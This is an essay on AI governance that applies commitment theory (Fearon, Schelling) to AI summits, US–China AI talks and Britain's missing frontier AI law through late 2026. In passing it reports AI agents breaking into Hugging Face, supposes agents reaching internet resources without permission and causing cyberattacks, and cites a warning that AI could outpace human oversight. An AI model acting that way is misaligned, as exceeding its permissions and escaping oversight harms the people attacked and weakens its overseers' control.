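A commitment is credible when others have reason to believe that a government will keep it, because breaking it would be difficult or would harm the government's interests. Sincerity is not enough, since a partner can't observe it and it may not last.

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon modelled a crisis in which two states keep escalating in public until one attacks or backs down. The further a leader has escalated, the more voters and political opponents at home will punish a retreat. Fearon called this punishment audience costs. A leader who would be punished heavily for backing down is less likely to bluff, so the other side has more reason to believe the threat.

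Fearon's argument about threats of war also applies to promises. In the prisoner's dilemma between countries A and B, if one country has strict rules, the other gets 4 from light rules and 3 from strict ones. A leader who has promised strict rules therefore does better to keep the promise if breaking it would mean losing more than 1 at home. But the same penalty would also hold the leader to strict rules if the other country cheated, for a payoff of −1 instead of 0. Promising only to match what the other country does is therefore safer. If both countries make that promise, the game becomes a stag hunt.

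Fearon's later article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways to show resolve. Leaders can tie their hands, so that they face a penalty only if they back down, or sink costs, by spending something at the outset that they can't recover. An AI security institute is mostly a sunk cost. It shows that a government takes the danger seriously but leaves it free to change its mind about regulation. A law ties the government's hands, because companies, courts and voters can see when it stops applying the law.

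The evidence for audience costs is mixed. In survey experiments, Michael Tomz (2007) found that Americans thought worse of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out of the dispute. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) studied real crises and concluded that leaders usually keep their threats vague, and that the public cares more about the result than about consistency. Audience costs are probably small for frontier AI. Few voters would notice if their government stopped sharing test results with another country, so a public promise not backed by law does little to constrain a leader.

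### How sure the other side needs to be

In the two-parliament example, 25 of the 100 members vote for a law of strictness 6 only if they expect the other country's rules to have a strictness of at least 5. Suppose the other government promises rules of strictness 6. It gets them through its domestic process with probability *p*, and otherwise the country's rules stay at 2. The expected strictness is 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is at least 5 only if *p* is at least 0.75.

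That standard is hard to meet when several things must go right for a promise to be kept. If the promise has a 90 percent chance each of passing the legislature, surviving the next election and being carried out by a competent agency, *p* is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The expected strictness is then 4.9, and the 25 members vote no.

A modest law already in force makes the promise easier to believe, because the partner has less to lose if it fails.

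| Strictness if the promise fails | Lowest *p* at which the partner will act |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 |

A government with a law at 4 can therefore credibly promise 6 with only a 50% chance of delivering it, but a government at 2 with the same chance can't.

Doubt can also be self-fulfilling. If members of one parliament put *p* at 0.7, they reject the strict law. The other parliament then sees that its partner is stuck at 2 and rejects its own strict law, so *p* falls to zero. Both parliaments might have passed the law if each had been slightly more confident in the other.

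The calculation assumes that legislators go by the average outcome. A legislator who mainly fears that their country will be the only one with strict rules will want *p* to be higher than 0.75. A partner can avoid much of the guesswork by passing a law that takes effect only when the other country's does, but the other country could still repeal its law later.

### When tied hands help

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, made a seemingly opposite argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that a negotiator who can't make concessions may get a better deal than one who can.

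Suppose two governments are dividing an agreement worth 10 in total, and each would accept any positive share. If A's legislature will reject anything below 7, and B knows this, B can take 3 or get nothing. A gains because its negotiator can't settle for less. But if B's legislature also insists on 7, the talks fail because the two win-sets don't overlap, meaning that no division would satisfy both legislatures.

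Schelling argued that a negotiator is stronger when the legislature at home will reject bad offers. This holds when the two sides are dividing a gain and neither doubts that the other will deliver, so it might apply to how Washington and Beijing share the cost of a joint testing programme. But when the other side's main worry is whether it will get what was promised, a legislature that might reject any offer makes its negotiator weaker.

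In most agreements, governments first have to bargain over terms and then enforce them, as Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, each has less reason to cheat, but more reason to hold out for good terms because it will have to live with them for longer.

The most useful legislature for a negotiator is therefore hard to satisfy before a deal and reliable afterwards. Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that involving legislatures makes a country's promises more credible. The many vetoes in Congress that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. A treaty is easier to undo than a law, as President George W. Bush showed in 2002 when he withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a Senate vote.

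There is little sign that constraints at home have helped American negotiators in talks on AI. The president controls chip exports and can make most concessions himself, so he can't easily cite Congress as a reason to refuse them. His weakness is in assuring other governments that the United States will keep its commitments. When Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026, he said the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Xi would have good reason to wonder what happens after that.

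### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Four AI summits between 2023 and 2026 produced many signatures and no binding agreement.

| Summit | What participants endorsed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on the risks of frontier AI, by 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power; the United States and China both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A leaders' declaration by ten countries and the EU; a ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU; safety commitments by 16 companies | China signed neither government text |
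| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, by about 60 countries and organisations, including China | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A voluntary declaration by more than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |

The Bletchley Declaration recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, but it didn't commit governments to legislate. Its most durable result was the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report.

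The most specific promises came from companies at the Seoul summit. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit and to set limits beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Publishing a framework has since become a legal duty in California, with New York and Illinois to follow. No American state has turned the promise to stop into law. The EU comes closest, because its code of practice has companies decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead, and following the code is one way to comply with the AI Act. The summit probably deserves only part of the credit, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published such frameworks in 2023, and the state legislators who made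 them compulsory were not carrying out an international agreement.

The ministers in Seoul did worse with their own promise to work on shared thresholds for severe risk in time for Paris, as the Paris statement contained none. By then the United States had a new government. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there, and the United States refused to sign the statement, nine months after signing both government texts in Seoul. Britain also refused, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

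The United States signed the declaration in New Delhi without returning to its earlier position. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could sign because the declaration required nothing of it, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of progress.

Leicht attributes the decline instead to the British hosts losing control of the subject as more governments took an interest and wanted to talk about other things, and to France then dropping the focus on safety altogether. This fits the change in agenda from Bletchley to Paris better than domestic weakness does, but it doesn't explain why governments that still cared about safety failed to legislate. South Korea did pass a national law in December 2024, after hosting. France was already subject to the EU's AI Act, and neither Britain nor India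 had a binding law by December 2026.

### The order that lasted less than fifteen months

The clearest reversal was in the United States. President Biden signed his order requiring companies to report training runs and safety tests on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, so the American delegation arrived with a binding rule to show. The Commerce Department had 90 days to put the reporting duty into effect. In September 2024 it proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised it when Biden left office.

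Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back as president and three weeks before the Paris summit. He did not need a vote in Congress or a new regulation. The safety institute continued under a new name, but the legal duty to report ended.

Audience costs did not stop Trump from repealing the order. They fall on the leader who makes a promise and put little pressure on a successor who campaigned against it. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, so Trump would have faced more criticism from his supporters for keeping it.

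A statute would probably have lasted longer than Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Although Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2025, repeal would normally have needed 60 votes in the Senate, where 99 members voted that July against blocking state AI laws. But Biden had no such statute to sign in 2023, so he could only issue an order or do nothing. For almost a year the order required developers to report, but foreign governments would have been unwise to treat it as permanent.

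### Washington and Beijing, May 2024 to December 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A technology director from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. According to the Chinese account in 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай: Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, the two sides discussed technological risks and global governance, and Beijing objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. They issued no joint statement.

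That November, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The Geneva channel ended with the change of president. The Asia Society mainly blames the channel's staff, who were generalist diplomats and security officials without technical expertise or authority over frontier models. But the channel was already in trouble, since the two governments had held no publicly known second round in the eight months before Biden left. Biden and Xi were also able to agree in Lima without a technical agency, because a statement about nuclear decisions did not require anyone to test a model or inspect a company.

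Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The Chinese government announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but two months later the US government had still not published an equivalent statement.

The first session took place in New York in September, during trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Both men are far more senior than the officials who met in Geneva and closer to their presidents, so they are better placed to make a deal, but neither runs an agency that tests frontier models. Putting AI under the trade talks also makes the AI dialogue vulnerable to trade disputes, and the current truce expires on 10 January 2027.

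Trump and Xi then met at the White House. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) agree on a dialogue about risks and benefits, a channel for reporting incidents and another exchange in or by November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had accepted that term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but the Chinese text called it the "AI Dialogue".

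They also disagree about where such talks should lead. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The incident channel is the most practical part of the agreement and the one that most needs domestic rules. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. After setting up reporting at home, the governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or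 economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Until companies have to report such accidents to the US government, the Chinese government may first learn of them from the news.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next stage of the talks to be broader, with the two sides exchanging best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, Abiri went further in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) and argued that the talks should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. American officials can describe how their testing centre works with companies, but the testing is voluntary because no federal law requires it, so they can't offer to apply an existing duty in return for a Chinese one.

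### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This would cover much more than the Lima understanding, which was about nuclear decisions.

But the promise is unclear. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says both countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that this account names no specific limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to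 approve each strike or only the whole operation. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Leaders face almost no political penalty for breaking an agreement like this. If either army lets a system choose its own targets next year, its government can say that the operation wasn't "major", or that a person was involved at some point. The agreement therefore gives neither side much reason to change its plans, though the presidents may have meant what they said, and an informal understanding is better than none if it gets the two militaries talking.

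Trump's other statements that week would not have helped Chinese officials judge his intentions. He said both leaders wanted regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the summit in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", but also said "we have to watch it".

The two governments scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Public reports leave it unclear whether that meeting took place. The presidents were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

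A separate military negotiation is better evidence that divisions at home can slow a deal. The American and Chinese armed forces were working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing had disclosed after Xi's visit in September. Progress was slow because officials within the American administration disagreed, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The memorandum is not an AI agreement, but its slow progress shows that the officials who have to write a deal can still disagree about it when the president is enthusiastic.

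### Would mistrust have been enough?

Rivalry between the United States and China could explain much of this record even if domestic institutions played no part. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits that might decide the race.

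The events of November support his view. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was tightening controls on China while he prepared to discuss safety with it. The rule required agencies to coordinate, which they can evidently do when they want to.

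Leicht (2025) rejects the idea that international AI governance is a coordination problem that a clever solution could fix. He argues that the United States needs little from other countries, because it could regulate its own developers if it wanted to. He adds that checking an agreement would expose secrets about models and computing power that both governments guard closely. Governments also revise their view of AI faster than diplomats can negotiate, so a bargain that initially suits everyone may lose all its support before talks end. He expects narrow deals made by leaders in reaction to events. The incident channel fits that forecast well, since Trump and Xi agreed on it two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

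Having a domestic law has not been enough either. Biden's reporting rule was in force when his officials went to Geneva, but they came back without an agreement. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and the EU imposes duties on frontier developers, but neither has persuaded Washington to adopt similar rules.

Mistrust alone does not rule out agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting missiles and missile defences in 1972, when each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. They had established agencies for arms control and could count launchers by satellite. Frontier AI systems cannot be counted so easily, which makes trustworthy domestic inspectors more important. A treaty can also limit both sides without being ratified. The US Senate never approved the second arms limitation treaty, signed in 1979, but both countries broadly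 kept to its limits for several years because each preferred them to an unrestricted arms race.

Relations between allies are a better test, since rivalry with China can't directly explain why friendly governments don't bind each other. The ten countries behind the Seoul leaders' declaration were all friendly, but they still settled for a text that imposes no duties. In September 2024 the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which is meant to be legally binding, but left ratification to a successor that opposes international regulation. Even here, the change in American policy owed more to the new president's preferences than to any inability to act.

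Domestic weakness therefore best explains why Washington's promises do not last or get put into practice. Biden's order ended with his presidency, and no federal reporting duty supports the incident channel. Rivalry and Trump's dislike of regulation better explain why Washington has not offered to limit its own developers. Even if that reluctance continued, a federal law on incident reports would make the channel more useful, because American officials would at least know what they had to tell Beijing.

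## Britain: summit host without a frontier AI law

Labour won a large majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for frontier AI developers, but by early December 2026, under its second prime minister, it still had not published a bill. A British government with such a majority can get almost any bill through the House of Commons, so its promise to legislate should be more credible than an American president's. Pressure from Washington, other priorities at home and divided ministries all seem to have contributed to the delay, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

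### A promise and its missed dates

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised safe AI through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch read out the government's planned laws, was vaguer. It said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to *The upcoming King's Speech*, a Computer Weekly column by the sponsor of a private member's bill on AI.

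Ministers planned a modest law. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had agreed to let governments test frontier models before release. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the bill would have made this a legal duty. Companies would have had to hand over large models to the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Published accounts of the bill don't mention a power to block the release of a model that did badly in testing, so it was probably milder than the EU's AI Act.

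The public record of what followed is short.

| Date | What ministers said or did |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year |
| December 2024 | Kyle appeared to tell MPs that the bill was at an advanced stage |
| February 2025 | Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told MPs that "there is no bill at the moment" |
| September 2025 | Liz Kendall replaced Kyle; the government had not yet published a consultation |
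| March 2026 | Still no bill and no consultation |

The government has delayed legislation even though it recognises the risks. In 2025, Kyle wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the government must consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

Voters were not holding ministers back either. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* cites YouGov polling in which nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator, and 90 percent wanted companies to need approval before training frontier models. Oddly, more people wanted approval than wanted a regulator to give it. Respondents may have been agreeing with any safeguard the pollster described, so the poll is weak evidence of which law they would have chosen.

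### Who delayed the bill

On 24 February 2025, The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align themselves with the Trump administration. Three unnamed Labour sources did not expect the bill before the summer. One said that a version had been ready for months, but that Trump's election had made its future uncertain and ministers were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

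That account combines two fears. Ministers may have worried about annoying Washington, which could retaliate over trade or access to technology, or about losing investment to countries with lighter rules. Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement that month, which fits the first fear. The second fits a reported plan by Peter Mandelson, Britain's ambassador in Washington, to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment.

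Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons technology committee, raised the same suspicion under her own name, but as a question. Her committee had asked Vallance whether the bill's absence was a response to JD Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of European regulation. The technology ministry replied that it was still refining its proposals and would consult in due course.

The dates only partly support the Trump explanation. In the month Trump won the election, Kyle said he would legislate, and he still seemed committed in December. In January 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer published an AI Opportunities Action Plan that put innovation first and made little mention of safety. So Number 10 may have changed its own priorities at about the time Trump took office, and might have done so under any American president. LabourList, which supports a bill, blames "competing priorities" for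 the delay and doesn't mention Washington.

The testing bill was originally separate from copyright policy, which also involved the culture ministry. In December 2024 the technology and culture ministries and the Intellectual Property Office consulted jointly on letting AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owners objected. Artists including Paul McCartney and Elton John campaigned against this, and the culture ministry represents their industry within government. In the spring of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended an unrelated data bill to protect copyright owners.

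Any AI bill would have given the Lords another chance to do that. By June 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers planned a single, larger bill on both safety and copyright. A copyright dispute could then delay a duty to test for dangerous capabilities, even if no minister objected to the testing. There is no public evidence that the culture ministry objected to it.

The Guardian and Jackson don't mention the Treasury or the business ministry as opponents of the bill either. The Treasury's visible role has been to provide money, with £500 million in the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in the previous Spending Review. Nobody has shown that the Treasury resisted the bill, though a finance ministry might be expected to oppose new obligations on a growing industry.

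The technology ministry also had mixed motives, because it was supposed to attract AI companies as well as regulate them. In May 2026, City AM's *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* reported that ministers there had spent months resisting closer alignment with the EU's AI rules. It quoted an unnamed person who told the Financial Times that Britain's laissez-faire approach was seen to have attracted investment.

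This was a weak reason not to regulate frontier developers. Those that sell in Europe already have to obey the AI Act, so a British copy of its duties on models would have added little to their costs. The ministers had a better case against the Act's rules for high-risk uses, which would have affected ordinary British businesses. Britain's lack of a frontier AI law did not guarantee investment either. OpenAI pulled out of a planned British data centre earlier in 2026, citing regulation and energy costs, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

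### The ministry disappears

Starmer resigned in the summer of 2026, and Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July. When he appointed his first cabinet, he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023. Its responsibilities for AI went to three places.

| New home | What it received |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister | AI strategy, AI in the public sector, the AI Security Institute |
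| Business ministry | Frontier and emerging technologies, AI adoption and preparedness, science policy, the state-backed Sovereign AI Fund |
| Culture ministry | Online safety, cyber security, the Government Digital Service, the government's AI incubator |

The government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* lists the first group. Ball's (2026) *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* and Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade* describe most of the rest. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister, became AI minister with the right to attend Cabinet, but was not a full member.

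Angela Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, gave the official reasons. She said technology underpinned all industry and public services and was not a separate sector, so it belonged throughout government. She also said AI required "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre", as quoted by Computer Weekly. These reasons are in tension, since one calls for spreading responsibility out and the other for concentrating it. Unnamed people cited in City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* said the idea came from the Cabinet Office, which gained the most important AI functions.

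Much of the criticism was about disruption. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, estimates that each new department costs at least £15 million at the outset and far more in lost productivity, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*. The institute warned in 2010 that such reorganisations were "usually poorly managed" and "always costly", according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster*. It also said that creating the now-abolished ministry had shown other countries that Britain took these sectors seriously, but acknowledged that the ministry had at first struggled for influence across government.

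Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. A consultant who worked with the government told Ball he didn't expect to get anything done before September or October.

A bill also needs a ministry to draft it, and after July it was hard to say which one would. The business ministry was responsible for frontier technologies, while the Cabinet Office was responsible for the strategy and the testers. Ball thought it was unclear how much of either portfolio Narayan would oversee from day to day. Whichever ministry drafts the bill, the negative coordination that weakens bills elsewhere is likely in London too. But the move put the testers closer to the prime minister, who can overrule the ministries. The reorganisation can't have caused the original failure to legislate, since the bill was already more than a year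 and a half late.

### The minister who didn't want a bill

Burnham had little to say about AI when he took office. After making inquiries that summer, the journalist Manthorpe concluded in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself.

At the United Nations in September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would draw up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Trump had rejected global control of AI there hours earlier. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reports that Burnham also used the speech to announce a defence partnership on AI with the United States. He was therefore opposing Washington's policy while asking for its cooperation.

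The same week, 22 countries, including Australia but not Britain, endorsed a declaration on frontier AI safety led by Finland and Norway. An unnamed person familiar with the government's thinking said ministers wanted international cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements at this stage might alienate the White House, according to a Politico report republished by the Armenian site mitk.am. This is the closest thing to direct testimony that fear of Washington shaped a British decision in 2026, but it concerns a declaration, and Burnham's AI minister gave quite different reasons for not having a law.

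At Labour's conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

Lawyers disagreed with the second claim. John Buyers of the law firm CMS says in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) that Narayan was "overstating the position". Training on unlicensed material may infringe copyright, but the owners usually respond by suing, and a developer can avoid that by buying licences. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain.

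Even if Narayan had been right about the law, his argument covered only models trained in Britain. Most of the frontier models that British people and public bodies use come from American companies. Copyright law would not show whether one of those models could attack a hospital's computers, but the bill Labour originally planned would have required the developer to let someone check.

Parliament was pressing for legislation by then, but its committees didn't all want the same law. Early in 2026 the regulators for equality, privacy and online safety told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI was changing faster than traditional regulation could. The equality regulator's budget had been frozen for more than a decade. In September the committee called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator.

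This evidence undermines the case for leaving AI to existing regulators. But far more ministries would have to agree to a bill covering discrimination, privacy, policing and welfare than to a bill on model testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's proposal in November focused more directly on frontier safeguards. If ministers wait until supporters of both approaches are satisfied, they may end up with neither bill.

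### The attack and the letter

In the last full week of November 2026, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the speed and nature of the attack showed that AI tools had enabled it. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

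Investigators had not established who was responsible, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that Burnham gave no breakdown of the reports. This makes it hard to tell whether the planned law would have helped. A duty to test new models before release would not have stopped an attacker who used an older model with published weights.

Burnham also cited a four-page letter from the AI Security Institute. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's two directors warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. This had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the extracts in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors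 were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They had seen no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

In the institute's tests, the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At the slower rate, AI that could complete a one-hour task would be able to complete a task of nearly three hours a year later. If the length doubled every five months, it would be able to complete one of more than five hours.

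Burnham had requested the letter. An unnamed source told Politico in early December that he had asked the institute to set out its strongest concerns in time for the hearing, according to the Greek site enikos.gr, which relayed the report. If so, the letter was not meant as a balanced survey of the evidence. The institute's directors still stated their uncertainty, which makes the letter more believable. Their view about current safety techniques doesn't depend on self-improvement happening soon.

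### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, from the United States in December 2026. Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He gave the MPs four "guardrails" for it. The table compares these guardrails with what governments already require of frontier developers.

| Guardrail | Duty in Britain | Duties elsewhere |
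|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | None | EU providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | None | Incident reports in California and the EU, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | None; the institute's tests are voluntary | The EU can appoint outside evaluators; Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
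| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | None specific to frontier developers | Partly covered by the duties above |

Burnham is asking the world for several things that parts of Europe and America already require and Britain does not. His cyber security policy includes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make providers of essential services such as energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street. But a frontier developer whose agent caused such an attack would have no equivalent duty to tell the British government.

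At the hearing, Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair himself. It gives ministries a place to settle disputes, with a chair who can overrule them. The usual exchange of comments on a draft involves no one with that power. Burnham did not announce a frontier AI bill for the committee to discuss.

Politico's sources described disagreement within the government about how serious this was. Some officials thought Burnham had needed a news story for a 90-minute hearing, while his allies said he made big interventions only on subjects he cared about. One person involved in the preparations said Burnham and his team were still working on the four principles the weekend before. An unnamed Labour MP called the approach chaotic and thought neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

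These accounts come from Politico by way of a translation on enikos.gr, and most of the people in them had an interest in making Burnham look either thoughtful or foolish. They describe disagreements over his sincerity and preparation, but none identifies a ministry that was blocking a frontier AI bill. Some of the criticism was on the record. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs Parliament's cross-party group on AI, thought the four principles needed much more work.

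The larger disagreement was about how far to go. Some in government favoured starting with technical standards that companies could largely police themselves, and seeking a formal global agreement on regulation later. The United States, China or both would probably resist such an agreement. The institute was due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit in December, but Andrew Strait, who led its work on societal resilience until August, thought fully developed standards would take years.

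Burnham told MPs that waiting until November 2027 to agree on safeguards would be too late. But Jonathan Black, a former British negotiator at the G20, expected only something very high-level in Miami, such as a speech, with detailed negotiations in 2027. The British government could draft its own law in the meantime without any other country's agreement.

### What the missing law costs Britain

The American testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what Britain's AI Security Institute receives (Associated Press, 2026). The British institute tests leading models before release, advises allied governments and, according to City AM, chairs the international network of such institutes. Chatham House says in *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) that the institute gives Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy". Other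 governments have good reason to listen to people who have examined the models, even if no statute governs their work.

This influence depends on seeing the models, and in September it emerged that Washington could interrupt that access. According to the same Politico report about Burnham's visit to New York, the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to American systems. Britain had no legal right of access to invoke against the instruction.

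A law might not have changed the result. Suppose a developer gives the institute a model whenever it would lose less by sharing than by refusing. Suppose also that refusing would lose it 1 unit, in goodwill, under the voluntary system, and 4 units under a law that kept untested models off the British market. A developer that would lose more than 4 units by sharing would refuse under either system.

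| Situation | Cost of sharing | Voluntary system | With a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | 0.5 | Shares | Shares |
| Tests may expose a serious flaw and delay the launch | 2 | Refuses | Shares |
| The White House tells the company not to share | 10 | Refuses | Refuses, and Britain loses the model |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the two sides are mostly talking about different situations. Supporters of the voluntary system can point to many ordinary releases in which it worked, but that record is little evidence of how it would work when a company has something to hide, which is when a statute is most useful. Neither system would overcome an American government willing to punish a company for cooperating, and Washington had shown in June, when it used export controls against Anthropic, that it could do so.

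A law could also damage the institute if companies began treating its researchers as inspectors and told them only what the law required. LabourList has called for the institute to become the regulator, which would increase this risk. New York has placed its oversight office in its financial regulator, and Britain could similarly let another body enforce the duty to test while the institute did the testing.

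A British law's effect on diplomacy is harder to judge. Marr argues in *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause, writes Andrew Marr* that control can't come from one country and "certainly not this one". He is probably right that a British statute wouldn't persuade Trump or Xi Jinping, since neither has followed the EU's example. Tom Ough of UnHerd, cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, argues that Britain would gain more leverage from open models and a massive expansion of its data centres. That might give Washington and Beijing more reason to bargain, but it would take years and wouldn't make British models safer.

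Burnham needs middle powers to build what one of Politico's sources called a coalition of the willing. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, feared that France, Canada and the EU would push the country out of a coordinating role if they could. The EU has an AI law, and Australia has announced one and signed the 22-country declaration. Australia is also a close American ally with a much smaller AI industry than Britain's, so dependence on the United States evidently doesn't stop a government from announcing a law or signing the declaration.

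Britain's record may harm it more than its lack of a frontier AI law. In the earlier example of two parliaments, a promise of strict rules needed at least a 75 percent chance of being kept. With Labour's majority, a British government that wanted a frontier AI law could probably offer better odds. But Labour has already promised one and not delivered it, even though no vote in Parliament blocked it, so a foreign negotiator would reasonably want to see a bill before relying on a second promise.

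## What has loosened the deadlock, and what has not

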